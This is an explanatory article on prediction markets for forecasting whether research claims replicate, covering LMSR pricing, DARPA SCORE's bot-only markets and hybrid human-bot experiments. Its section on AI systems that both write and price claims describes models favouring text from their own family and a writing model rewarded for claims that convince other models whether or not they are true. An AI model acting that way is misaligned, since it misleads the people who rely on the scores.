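# AI forecasters as traders and market makers on research claims

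## How a market on research claims works and why AI traders are proposed

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts whose value depends on an uncertain event. A typical contract pays 1 dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to profit by buying below 70 cents or selling above it. These trades move the price, which economists read as the traders' joint estimate of the event's probability. Prediction markets have covered elections, sports, business forecasts and the spread of infectious diseases.

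A research-claim market applies the same device to science. A research claim is a specific statement from a study that later evidence can support or contradict, and the contract pays if the claim is supported. The usual test is a replication, in which a team repeats the study with new data to see if it gets the same result. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of betting on research claims to the economist Robin Hanson, who in 1995 proposed gambling as a way of "saving science". Four projects published between 2015 and 2018 recruited researchers to bet on a total of 104 findings, mostly from psychology and economics. In 73% of cases, the final price was above one half for a finding that replicated or below one half for one that did not.

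All the traders in those markets were people, but several research groups now want AI systems to do some or all of the trading. An AI forecaster gives a probability for a claim, and an AI trader is an AI forecaster that also buys and sells contracts based on its own estimates. A market can be bot-only, where only programs trade, or hybrid, where programs and people trade together. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) uses the older term "artificial prediction market" for the bot-only kind, a simulated market run to produce probability estimates.

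### From a claim to a settled contract

Suppose a psychology paper reports that people remember a list of words better after a ten-minute walk. That claim doesn't specify what result would count against it, so the market operator has to turn it into a yes-or-no question before anyone can bet on it. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) used the usual criterion, under which a claim replicates if the new study finds an effect in the same direction as the original, with a p-value below 0.05. (A p-value below 0.05 means that an effect at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect.) One contract on the word-list claim pays 1 if the replication finds a significant improvement after walking, and a second contract pays 1 if it does not.

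Traders read the original article, the replication team's published plan and a short summary, then buy and sell contracts. Someone who has seen similar effects vanish in larger samples buys "will not replicate", while a memory researcher who trusts the method buys "will replicate". Once the replication team has its result, the operator settles the market by deciding which contract pays, and traders receive 1 for each winning contract they hold.

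The price forecasts the outcome of a single replication, which Liu and colleagues call "only a proxy for truth". Chandrashekar and colleagues told their traders that each replication had at least a 95% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. But replications in social psychology tend to find effects about half the original size, so a replication can miss an effect that is real but smaller than first reported.

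A worse problem is that most claims are never replicated. Liu and colleagues worked in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which wanted confidence scores for more than 6,000 claims from the social and behavioural sciences. The programme planned about 250 replications, roughly 4% of the total, so contracts on the remaining claims had no result to settle on. Traders who can guess which claims will be replicated have good reason to study those and neglect the others. If the operator also uses prices to choose what to replicate, a trader with a large position has reason to manipulate prices so that studies that suit that position are chosen. Liu and colleagues responded with decision markets, in which both prices and chance determine which studies are chosen. For claims not expected to be replicated, they added a rule that pays forecasters based on how their answers compare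 with one another's.

### The formula behind the price

On an ordinary exchange, every trade needs another trader on the other side, and in a small market there may be none. Chen and Pennock (2012) note in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* that few people bother with a market in which nobody else trades, and that anyone who does post an offer reveals what they know with little chance of gaining by it. The remedy is a market maker, a person or program that always offers to buy and sell. Others can then trade at any time, and even a single well-informed trader can move the price.

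The commonest formula for an automated market maker is Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). The program keeps count of two numbers: q1, the "will replicate" contracts in traders' hands, and q2, the "will not replicate" contracts. From them it computes a cost function,

C = b·ln(e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and b is a constant that the operator picks. A trade costs whatever it adds to C. The price of a contract is the rate at which C rises as someone buys a tiny amount more of it, which for "will replicate" comes to

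p = e^(q1/b) / (e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b)).

The prices of the two contracts always add up to 1.

If the market on the word-list claim opens with b = 100 and no contracts sold, both prices start at 0.50. One trader buys 50 "will replicate" contracts, and then a sceptic buys 30 "will not replicate" contracts.

| Event | q1 | q2 | C | Cost of the trade | Price of "will replicate" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
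| Market opens | 0 | 0 | 69.3 | – | 0.50 |
| First trader buys 50 "will replicate" | 50 | 0 | 97.4 | 28.1 | 0.62 |
| Second trader buys 30 "will not replicate" | 50 | 30 | 109.8 | 12.4 | 0.55 |

The first trader pays about 56 cents a contract, more than the opening price of 50 cents, because the price rises during the purchase. If the claim replicates, this trader collects 50 and gains 21.9. If it doesn't, the trader loses the full 28.1. The operator has taken in 40.5 from the two traders. If the claim replicates, the operator pays out 50 and loses 9.5. If it doesn't, the operator makes a profit of 10.5.

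That loss is capped. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on markets in combined bets, shows that under the LMSR the operator's loss equals b times the logarithm of the winning contract's final price divided by its opening price, whatever happened in between. (Here 100·ln(0.55/0.50) gives the 9.5 again.) No price can exceed 1, so if a market opens at 0.50, the operator can lose at most b·ln 2, about 69 in this example, however many people trade and however much they know. Chen and Pennock treat the loss as the cost of gathering information. It is a subsidy that gives informed people a reason to trade.

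The constant b sets how much money it takes to move the price. With b = 10, the same purchase of 50 contracts would move the price to 0.99, and the operator would risk only about 7. A low b therefore limits the operator's loss but lets one careless trade move the price a long way. The operator can also choose the opening price. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) does this by adding a term to the formula, which has the same effect as counting contracts that nobody holds. With b = 100, for example, 85 imaginary "will replicate" contracts open the market at 0.70. Opening near the final price saves part of the subsidy, but a bad opening price adds to it. At the same b, a market that opens at 0.90 can lose about 230 if the claim fails.

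### Judging a forecaster

Once contracts have settled, anyone can check how accurate the prices were. The standard measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a claim that replicated and 0 for one that did not. If a forecaster gives 0.9 to a claim that replicates and 0.3 to one that fails, the score is the average of 0.1² and 0.3², or 0.05. If the two outcomes were reversed, the score would be 0.65. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time always scores 0.25, so 0.25 serves as the baseline.

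A good Brier score takes two skills. Calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about one in five of the claims given a probability of 0.2 should replicate. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to claims that hold up than to claims that fail. A forecaster can have either skill without the other. Suppose 50 of 100 claims replicate. Someone who answers 0.5 every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which claims are good. Someone else answers 0.95 for every claim that replicates and 0.75 for every claim that fails. The second forecaster never ranks a bad claim above a good one but scores 0.28, worse than the first forecaster's 0.25. The second is still far more useful to a funder who has money to repeat ten of the hundred studies, and a simple rescaling would correct the probabilities.

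The Brier score also depends on the claims being forecast. The Center for Open Science, a US non-profit that runs contests in predicting replications, splits the score into calibration, "resolution" (the part that rewards discrimination) and uncertainty, which grows as the replication rate nears 50%. If 90 claims in 100 replicate, a forecaster who says 0.9 every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual claims. Comparing Brier scores from two different sets of claims can therefore be very misleading.

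### What 28 human markets achieved

Chandrashekar and colleagues ran their markets on experiments that students and early-career researchers, coordinated from the University of Hong Kong, were repeating. The original studies were classics of social psychology and judgement and decision-making, with a median of more than 1,000 citations. Traders signed up through academic mailing lists and social media. Each received $50 worth of points, later paid out in gift cards, and had two weeks to trade, in December 2019 for the first 12 claims and in September 2020 for the other 16. On average, 48 people made 95 trades on each claim in the first round, and 40 people made 68 trades on each claim in the second.

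Sixteen of the 28 claims (57%) replicated. The final prices averaged 0.70, so the traders overestimated the replication rate, as traders had in the earlier projects, although with so few claims the gap could be due to chance. With 0.5 as the cutoff, prices predicted the correct outcome for 18 claims (64%), two more than if every claim had been predicted to replicate. The Brier score was 0.22. A forecaster who knew only the overall replication rate and gave every claim a 57% chance would have scored about 0.245.

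Prices carried some information about which claims were sound. Their correlation with the outcomes was 0.43, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.07 to 0.69, and the correlations in the two rounds were 0.08 and 0.56. The traders also filled in a survey before the markets opened, and the plain average of their answers got 18 claims right as well, with a Brier score of 0.24. Chandrashekar and colleagues doubt whether a market's small gain over a survey is worth the extra expense. They did not preregister an analysis plan, they consider 28 claims too few for firm conclusions, and they present forecasts as a complement to replications and a poor substitute for them.

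Their paper also describes a much simpler predictor, the original p-value. In the four earlier projects, findings with an original p-value below 0.005 replicated 74% of the time, and those with higher p-values 28% of the time. Whether a finding fell below that threshold had a correlation of 0.46 with the outcomes, compared with 0.58 for the market prices. A program can apply this rule to any paper instantly, which partly explains why machine forecasters seemed feasible long before their forecasts looked good.

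### The argument from cost and scale

The trading points for those 28 markets came to about 200 dollars a claim, counting only people who traded and leaving out everyone's time. Larger projects spread a similar crowd across more claims. In the first round of Liu and colleagues' markets, 508 people registered, 218 traded, and they made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, fewer than six per claim. Sarah Rajtmajer, an information scientist at Pennsylvania State University whose group built trading bots for the same DARPA programme, called human markets "expensive and slow" in Penn State's *Scientists tap AI betting agents to help solve research reproducibility concerns*, and added: "It just doesn't scale." She and her colleague C. Lee Giles accept that people tend to predict replications better than bots, and they propose combining the two.

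Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a more general version of the case. He expects AI to make possible "millions of mini-markets" on questions that each matter little, where low trading volume now keeps markets from working, in an essay quoted by Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024). The blog post *how ai will save prediction markets* lists repairing scientific peer review among the uses he proposes. A few research claims matter enormously, but most fit his description and would never draw 40 traders for two weeks.

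The number of research claims keeps rising. According to the Center for Open Science, researchers published more than 10 million works in 2024, compared with slightly fewer than 4 million in 2000, while the number of reviewers has grown more slowly. The center expects AI-generated research to shift the bottleneck in the growth of knowledge from production to evaluation.

This has already begun to happen in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript, according to Retraction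 Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the company revised 14 more.

A market on a mathematical claim doesn't need new data to settle, because a computer can check a proof written in Lean, a programming language made for that purpose. But only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release of 700 AI mathematical works came with a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the work to prove correct or fixable but worries about the rest. Even when there is a Lean version, someone still has to confirm that the code matches the claim. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for an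 earlier OpenAI proof, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion, did not correspond to the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. There are hundreds of manuscripts and few qualified readers, so a rough probability that each is correct would at least help those readers decide where to start.

However, this argument supports cheap forecasts of any kind, and an AI forecaster can state a probability without a market. A market adds a way to combine many forecasts according to how much each forecaster stakes. It also lets anyone who thinks the price is wrong trade to correct it, and profit if they are right.

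### Three jobs and three doubts

An AI system could do three jobs in such a market, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. It could trade, which means forming an estimate, comparing it with the price and deciding how much to risk, repeatedly as others move the price. It could set the opening price, a single forecast made before anyone trades. Or it could act as a market maker, keeping quotes open. Under the LMSR, market making needs no intelligence because a formula sets the prices. It takes skill on exchanges that match buyers with sellers, where a market maker has to choose its own prices and, when news arrives, revise them before better-informed traders take its money.

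The opening price deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. In a busy market, trading soon replaces a poor opening price. If nobody trades, it remains the market price even though it is one model's opinion.

Trading by many AI systems does not remove that worry, because the systems may make the same errors. People misjudge claims for different reasons, so some of their mistakes cancel out. AI traders often run on the same few models, trained on much the same text, so they may be wrong about the same claims in the same direction. Suppose twenty copies of one forecaster all give the word-list claim a probability of 0.8. They buy until the price reaches 0.8, which looks like agreement among twenty traders but reflects the information of only one. In a market with b = 100, a memory researcher who believes the probability is 0.3 would have to stake about 98 to bring the price down to that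 level, and the bots might then buy it back up.

That researcher may well decide not to trade, and the market then loses what she knows. Some of what specialists know about a finding is never published, such as which laboratories' results tend to replicate or which measure works only when its inventor uses it. Rajtmajer would like bot markets to draw on what she calls "intangible human wisdom." If AI traders take most of the easy profit within minutes of a market's opening, specialists have less reason to trade, and AI traders trained on published text have no other source for that knowledge.

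The hardest case is when AI systems both write and price the claims. If the writing model overlooked a flaw, a similar model is likely to overlook it too when setting a price. Models may also show self-preference, a tendency to rate text from themselves or their own family more highly than it deserves. And if the developer uses the market price to reward the writing model, this favors claims that other models find convincing, whether or not they are true. Replications would reveal which convincing claims are false, but only a small share of claims are replicated.

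## The bot-only replication markets built for a US defence research programme

Liu and colleagues ran their markets for Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE), a programme that DARPA started in 2019. The US Department of Defense uses social science to design plans, guide investments and model how societies behave, and it wanted a quick way to tell which findings to rely on. According to The New York Times (2026), Adam Russell, the DARPA manager who had the idea, imagined a kind of credit score for science. Officials could base a policy on a finding with a good score. In its call for proposals, quoted by Social Science Space (2019), DARPA asked for automatic scores at least as reliable as the best methods that use human experts.

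The programme grew to 865 researchers, and the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes how they divided the work. The center sampled claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, and coordinated replications of some of those claims. Two teams, Liu and colleagues' Replication Markets and the University of Melbourne's repliCATS, collected forecasts from people. In repliCATS, people estimated whether a claim would replicate, discussed it in a group and then estimated again.

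Three more teams built systems to do the same job. A group at the University of Southern California built MACROSCORE, which links claims from many articles into one network and adds data on citations, co-authorship and social media, according to USC ISI's *Scoring Scientific Research*. The company TwoSix Technologies built A+. Rajtmajer's group at Penn State built Synthetic Markets, in which only programs trade.

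### How the bots trade

The Penn State bots are trained statistical agents, not language models, and they can't process a paper's text. *A Synthetic Prediction Market for Estimating Confidence in Published Work* (Rajtmajer, Griffin and colleagues, 2022) describes a separate program that converts each paper into 41 features, which are the only information the bots have about it. Seven of the features are statistical, such as the p-value, the sample size and the number of hypotheses tested. The other 34 describe the paper's context, including how often other papers cite it and for what purpose, how much its authors have published, how highly cited its journal is, and whether it acknowledges funding.

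Two features, such as sample size and p-value, would place each paper as a point on a graph, with similar papers close together. With 41 features the graph has 41 dimensions, but distance works the same way. In *Design and Analysis of a Synthetic Prediction Market using Dynamic Convex Sets*, Nakshatri, Menon and colleagues (2021) place each bot at the point of one past paper whose replication result is known. If that paper replicated, the bot buys only "will replicate" contracts, and if it failed, only "will not replicate" contracts. The bot can trade on a new paper only if that paper falls within a region around its own, shaped like a stretched sphere. In effect, each bot bets that papers similar to its own will have the same replication result.

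The bot values its contract at

v = S(α·(1 − D) + w·(p − p0)),

where S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. D is the squared distance between the new paper and the bot's own, with a separate weight for each feature, scaled so that D is 0 at the centre of the region and 1 at its edge. The constant α sets how quickly the value falls with distance. The last term responds to trading: p − p0 is the change in the contract's price since the market opened, and a bot with a positive w raises its valuation as the price climbs, while a bot with a negative w lowers it.

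A bot buys one contract if its valuation exceeds the cost by at least 10%. It then checks again at random later times until the market closes or its cash runs out. An LMSR program sells the contracts, with a liquidity constant equivalent to b = 100 in the word-list example.

Suppose a bot has α = 3 and w = 0, and its past paper replicated. If a new paper has exactly the same features, the bot values "will replicate" at 0.95 and buys at the opening price of 0.50. If the new paper lies on the edge of the region, the bot values the contract at 0.50 and doesn't buy, because the opening price leaves no profit margin. Once the price reaches 0.80, the bot buys only if it values the contract at 0.88 or more, so the new paper has to lie within about 58% of the distance from the centre to the edge. The part of the region where a bot buys therefore shrinks as the price rises, and only the bots with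 the most similar past papers keep buying.

The settings (the size of each region, α and w) come from an evolutionary algorithm. In the version that Nakshatri and colleagues tested, it works like this:

1. The algorithm places five bots on every paper in the training set and gives them random settings.
2. It runs a market on each training paper, settles it with the known result and works out what each bot gained or lost.
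3. Of the five bots on a given paper, it keeps the three that did best and deletes the other two.
4. It fills the gaps with new bots that combine the survivors' settings and add random changes. These changes get smaller as the market's error falls.
5. It goes back to step 2, 20 times over in these tests and 50 times in the replication market.

The final price of "will replicate" is the paper's score. Rajtmajer and colleagues consider the record of trades an advantage over other kinds of machine learning, because anyone can look up which bots bought and so which past papers contributed to a score.

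However, that price may not be a reliable probability. Nakshatri and colleagues show that if the same bots kept buying with unlimited money, the price would go to 0 or 1, depending only on which side had more bots. If a paper lies near the edges of two opposing bots' regions, the price can also oscillate forever, which they interpret as indecision. Limiting the bots' cash prevents both outcomes, but then the final price depends partly on how much cash the designer gives them. *Integrating measures of replicability into scholarly search* (2023), which uses a later version of the market, lists the starting cash, the number of bots, the market's duration and the LMSR constant among the settings that control its performance.

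### The early results

Rajtmajer and colleagues tested the market on 192 papers from five finished replication projects, three in psychology, one in experimental economics and one that repeated social science experiments. They used cross-validation, training the bots on about four-fifths of the papers (153), testing them on the remaining 39 and repeating this until every paper had been in a test set. Each bot started with five units of cash, and every market opened at 0.50.

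The market predicted the result correctly for 89% of the papers it scored, but it scored only 68 of the 192 (35%). No bot traded on the other 124 because no past paper was similar enough. Rajtmajer and colleagues present this low coverage as a trade-off for high accuracy and point out that human markets also suffer from low participation. They add that bots traded on more papers when the training set was larger.

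That is a fair defence if the user can leave the difficult papers to someone else, but DARPA wanted a score for every claim. Flipping a coin for the 124 papers without a score would give an accuracy of about 64% over all 192, compared with the 73% that human markets had reached in earlier projects. The 68 scored papers may also have been the easy ones, which any method would have got right.

Nakshatri and colleagues had also tried the same kind of market on medical records, and the results gave further reason for caution. The task was to tell which patients had heart disease. A random forest, a standard method that takes a vote among many decision trees, did better than the market on five of six random splits of the data. On one split it got 97% of patients right, while the market got 87%. Nakshatri and colleagues attributed the gap to the bots' simple regions, which generalised poorly, and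 to the patients for whom no bot traded. The two methods tied at 99.8% on a task that involved deciding whether the two records in each of 2,646 pairs of patent records named the same inventor.

The Penn State group later trained its bots on more data. *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work* (2023) used the outcomes of 400 replications and expert evaluations from SCORE, and *Integrating measures of replicability into scholarly search* used 446 outcomes. The extra data didn't obviously fix the problem. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, which mainly concerns people trading alongside the bots, the bot-only market's final prices all lay between about 0.62 and 0.76, according to a review on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints. The market therefore predicted "will replicate" for all 30 test claims.

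### How many claims replicated

The SCORE results came out in April 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. The replications found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original for 151 claims, or 55.1% (95% confidence interval 49.2% to 60.9%). Some papers contributed several claims, and if each paper counts once, the rate is 49.3% (43.8% to 54.7%). A forecaster who always predicted that a claim would replicate would therefore have been right about half the time.

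Small samples do not explain the failures if the original effects were as large as reported, because the median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The effects were much smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10 compared with 0.25 in the original studies. Tyner and colleagues expected some of this drop because they repeated only positive results, and a study that finds a positive result partly by luck tends to overstate the effect.

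They also judged the replications by 12 other criteria, and the success rate by paper ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate came from testing whether the original effect lay within the replication's confidence interval, and the highest from pooling the old and new data, which counts the original result towards its own replication. In a research-claim market, the same claim can pay out under one settlement rule and not under another, so a bot that has learned to predict one criterion may look inaccurate when the operator settles by a different one.

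### People did better than the three machines

*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that Synthetic Markets, MACROSCORE and A+ all "failed to discriminate between replicable and non-replicable claims". The systems were somewhat better at matching the spread of the human experts' judgements. The Center for Open Science says that none of the three was consistently effective, and concludes that earlier evidence for machine prediction should be treated with some caution.

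The two human methods did better. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody et al., 2026) checked both against 37 high-powered replications. It reports accuracy, the share of claims called correctly, and AUC, the chance that a forecaster scored a randomly chosen claim that replicated higher than a randomly chosen claim that failed. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

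| Method | Median accuracy (range) | Median AUC (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Replication Markets | 73% (68–76%) | 0.76 (0.72–0.82) |
| repliCATS | 68% (59–78%) | 0.76 (0.68–0.81) |

The Center for Open Science gives success rates of 76% and 78% for the two methods "by best performing metric". These figures match the upper ends of the accuracy ranges in the table, although the center lists the two teams in the opposite order. The medians are a safer guide. According to *repliCATS-SCORE*, a description of the repliCATS team's data, the team combined its participants' estimates with 38 formulas. The lead of whichever formula looks best once the outcomes are known is probably partly luck, and that formula would probably do a little worse on new claims.

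The test also covered only 37 claims, so each one moves the accuracy by almost three percentage points, and the sampling error on 73% is roughly 14 points either way. The New York Times reports that the experts were right about three-quarters of the time on a larger set of 132 replications. That agrees with the 73% from the earlier projects, so the human result looks fairly solid, though its exact size is less certain.

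Brian Nosek, who directs the Center for Open Science, told the newspaper that the machine forecasts were "picking up some kind of signal" but would have to become far more accurate before anyone could use them alone. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) found that correlations among the replication outcomes and the human and machine predictions had a median of 0.23 and ranged from −0.10 to 0.47. These correlations are weak, and they cover the human forecasts as well as the machine ones. DARPA had asked for machines that equalled the best human methods, and all three systems fell short.

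### Why the early accuracy did not last

The simplest reason is that the bots had too few examples. Splitting each of 41 features into "high" and "low" gives about two trillion combinations, and the early market had 153 training papers to cover them, so most new papers are far from every training paper. A bot with a small region doesn't trade on them, and a bot with a large region trades on papers that have little in common with its own.

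Nakshatri and colleagues proved that a market of this design can fit any finite set of examples, as long as no two examples have identical features and different outcomes. In the proof, each example has its own bot, with a region small enough to exclude every other example. A market built this way memorises its examples, so good results on known papers do not guarantee good results on new ones.

Cross-validation is meant to catch memorisation by testing on papers outside the training set, but in the 2022 test those papers came from the same five projects as the training papers. Rajtmajer and colleagues note that large replication projects have reported success rates between 36% and 78%. A bot that used a paper's journal, age and citation record to infer which project it probably belonged to could therefore score well without using any information about the claim itself. Suppose half the papers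 come from a project where 36% replicate and half from one where 78% do. Predicting failure for the first group and success for the second is right 71% of the time. Nobody has shown that the bots did this, but a test within the same projects can't rule it out. Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, also tested statistical models by cross-validation on four such projects, so the same doubt applies to those models.

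The SCORE claims came from a wider range of fields than those in the earlier projects, which repeated experiments, mostly in psychology. Only 58 of the 164 papers in the SCORE replications were from psychology (some of them health research), and the rest came from business, economics, education, political science and sociology. Many of the replications used existing data, such as surveys and government statistics, that the original authors had not analysed. A sample of 80 can be ordinary for a laboratory experiment but far too small for a study of voters, so a bot that has learned about sample sizes from laboratory experiments may misjudge such studies.

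Most of the features also bear only indirectly on whether the effect exists. The number of authors or the prestige of the journal, for example, may correlate with sound research in some fields. Abatayo and colleagues compared measures of repeatability with other possible indicators of credibility and found a median correlation of only 0.08. In the 2022 design, the features described the whole paper, but the market scored only the main claim in the abstract. Two claims from the same paper would have had identical features and so the same price, even if one replicated and the other failed. Rajtmajer and colleagues were already working on features for individual claims.

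Another explanation may matter most. Replication outcomes were scarce, while SCORE had collected thousands of human judgements, and according to the 2026 paper, all three systems were designed to predict those judgements. A machine that learns to imitate experts inherits their mistakes and adds its own. Suppose the experts' scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcomes, and the machine's scores have a correlation of 0.4 with the experts'. If the machine has no information about the outcomes beyond what it learned from the experts, its correlation with the outcomes is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. In a test with 100 claims, that would be hard to distinguish from zero.

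Before the SCORE results appeared, AI as Normal Technology's *ML is useful for many things, but not for predicting scientific replicability* opposed an earlier proposal to let machine learning decide which studies researchers should repeat by hand. The developers of the three SCORE systems conclude that machine assessments may complement human reasoning, but that their weak performance and risk of bias call for careful evaluation before anyone uses them in practice.

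It is uncertain how far that verdict extends to newer AI forecasters. The Penn State bots could not detect that an experiment lacked a control group or that a conclusion did not follow from the data, because their 41 features did not include such information. A language model can at least read the methods section. In the Center for Open Science's later contest for automated forecasts, no team beat the 0.25 baseline in the first round, every team did in the second, and only 8 of 15 did in the third.

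## Hybrid markets in which researchers traded alongside bots

Before the SCORE results came out, the Penn State group thought its bots would be most useful in a market that people could join. The bots could price papers that resembled their training examples, and researchers could catch what the 41 features left out. Nagar and Malone (2011), in *Making Business Predictions by Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Prediction Markets*, had already combined forecasts from people and AI programs and found the combined forecasts more accurate and more robust than those from either group alone.

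### Simulated people and a pilot

Chakravorti, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration*, began with a simulation that used the 192 papers from the group's early tests. In place of people, they added some programs that always bought the correct contract, some that always bought the wrong one and some that bought at random. The researchers scored the market by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when the market wrongly predicts that a claim will replicate and when it misses a claim that does replicate.

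In the best configuration, one always-correct trader for every 1,000 bots raised F1 from 0.84 to 0.93. One always-wrong trader per 1,000 lowered it to 0.34. Random traders did little harm, with F1 still at 0.82 when they made up half the pool.

One trader had such a large effect because few bots traded. On average, about 35 of the 1,080 bots took part in a market, and in the five best configurations they traded on only 35% to 37% of the claims. When no bot traded on a claim, a single purchase decided the market's prediction. The simulation is therefore better evidence about thin markets than about people, who are rarely right or wrong every time.

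In 2022 the group had 33 graduate students trade alongside bots on 12 claims, in sessions of one or two hours. *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work* reports an average gap between price and outcome of 0.497 in the hybrid markets and 0.552 with bots alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The hybrid markets predicted 6 of the 12 outcomes correctly, while predicting that every claim would replicate would have been correct for 9.

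The bots alone had made no trades on five of the claims, but they started trading on four of those once the students did, probably because buying one contract makes the opposite one cheaper. A bot that would not buy "will replicate" at 0.50 may buy it at 0.40 after a sceptic has pushed the price down.

### The April 2023 experiment

The larger experiment, published in 2026 as *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, covered six fields: economics, sociology, psychology, marketing, political science and education. The team trained the bots on 402 replication outcomes, 252 of them from psychology, and held back 30 SCORE claims for the test, five in each field. Nobody had published the outcomes of those 30 replications, so the traders couldn't look them up.

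The team emailed researchers at US universities and recruited 97 people who had a PhD or were studying for one. Each field had one online event, with five markets that ran for 12 hours. Participants received the papers two days in advance. In economics, sociology and psychology, the team also ran markets with people only. Attendance across the six events totaled 214, an average of more than two events per person. PREreview points out that some participants may have traded outside their own discipline, which would weaken the idea that they contributed specialist knowledge.

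Each person received 40 dollars for taking part and 25 dollars to trade in each market. After an event, the team randomly picked one of the event's five markets and let participants who had made at least three trades keep their cash from it. Since nobody knew in advance which market would count, everyone had a reason to take all five seriously.

In training, a market lasted 60 rounds, but the live markets ran one round per second for 12 hours, or 43,200 rounds (about 39,000 after software delays). At their training speed, the bots could have finished trading within about a minute, before most people had logged in. The team therefore lowered lambda, the setting that controls how often bots come to the market, so that only a few could trade in any second. Bots and people could both trade only one contract at a time. The bots still had some advantages, because the software processed their trades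 before any human trades in each round and they could trade without breaks.

Each bot also received 500 dollars, enough to keep it trading for all 12 hours. With these amounts fixed, the team tuned lambda and the liquidity constant b to balance the bots' influence against the people's. It did not publish the number of bots or the final settings, so outsiders can't check how well this worked. If there was just one bot for each training paper, the bots held 201,000 dollars in total, while the 40 people held at most 1,000 dollars in total.

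### Did the hybrid markets do better?

The team measured accuracy by mean absolute error, the average gap between the final price and the outcome (1 or 0). Unlike the Brier score, this measure does not square the gaps. Lower is better, and pricing every claim at 0.50 would score 0.50. The table also shows how many participants made a profit in the market that counted for payment.

| Field | Bots only | Hybrid | People only | Participants who made a profit |
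|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.452 | 0.411 | 0.414 | 20 of 40 |
| Sociology | 0.472 | 0.424 | 0.536 | 14 of 33 |
| Psychology | 0.528 | 0.523 | 0.378 | 12 of 40 |
| Marketing | 0.430 | 0.490 | – | 11 of 33 |
| Political science | 0.480 | 0.386 | – | 18 of 37 |
| Education | 0.458 | 0.488 | – | 13 of 31 |

According to the paper's abstract, hybrid markets match or outperform bot-only markets "except for a few cases". The exceptions are marketing and education, two of the six fields, and the hybrid's lead in psychology is only 0.005. Also in psychology, people trading without bots did much better than the hybrid, which contradicts the claim in the paper's final section that hybrids consistently matched or beat people-only markets.

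According to the paper's text, the people-only market performed better in economics, but the table shows a lower error for the hybrid market (0.411 against 0.414). Recalculating both averages from the published prices confirms the table, though the difference is too small to matter.

The other, more serious problem is that for one sociology claim that did replicate, the paper gives a people-only price of 0.23 but labels the market's prediction "replicates", a mismatch pointed out on PREreview. The published people-only error in sociology, 0.536, uses the 0.23. But 0.23 may be the price of the opposite contract. The correct price would then be 0.77, and the error would be 0.428, almost the same as the hybrid's 0.424. The hybrid's only large lead over people may therefore come from a typing error.

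Mean absolute error is also a poor measure for probabilities, because it rewards exaggeration. Seventeen of the 30 claims replicated, so a forecaster who gave every claim a probability of 1 would have had a mean absolute error of 0.433, better than the bots (0.470) and the hybrid (0.454). That forecaster's Brier score would also have been 0.433, which is worse than the baseline of 0.25.

The next table was newly calculated from the published final prices. A price counts as correct if it was on the right side of 0.5, and AUC again measures how well the prices rank the claims.

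| Market | Claims | Right calls | Mean absolute error | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots only | 30 | 17 | 0.470 | 0.249 | 0.62 |
| Hybrid | 30 | 16 | 0.454 | 0.246 | 0.65 |
| Bots only, three fields | 15 | 8 | 0.484 | 0.262 | 0.60 |
| Hybrid, three fields | 15 | 7 | 0.453 | 0.258 | 0.75 |
| People only, three fields | 15 | 9 | 0.443 | 0.244 | 0.66 |
| People only, if 0.23 should be 0.77 | 15 | 10 | 0.407 | 0.208 | 0.77 |

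The bots' prices were all bunched well above 0.5, so the bots were right only on the 17 claims that replicated. Their average price was 0.67 for claims that replicated and 0.66 for claims that failed. Their error was largest in psychology, the field that supplied most of their training data.

The hybrid prices ranged much more widely, from 0.35 to 0.90, so people clearly affected them, but this didn't make the prices more accurate overall. The hybrid's Brier score was 0.246, the same as a forecaster would have got by giving every claim a 57% chance, which was the replication rate for these 30 claims.

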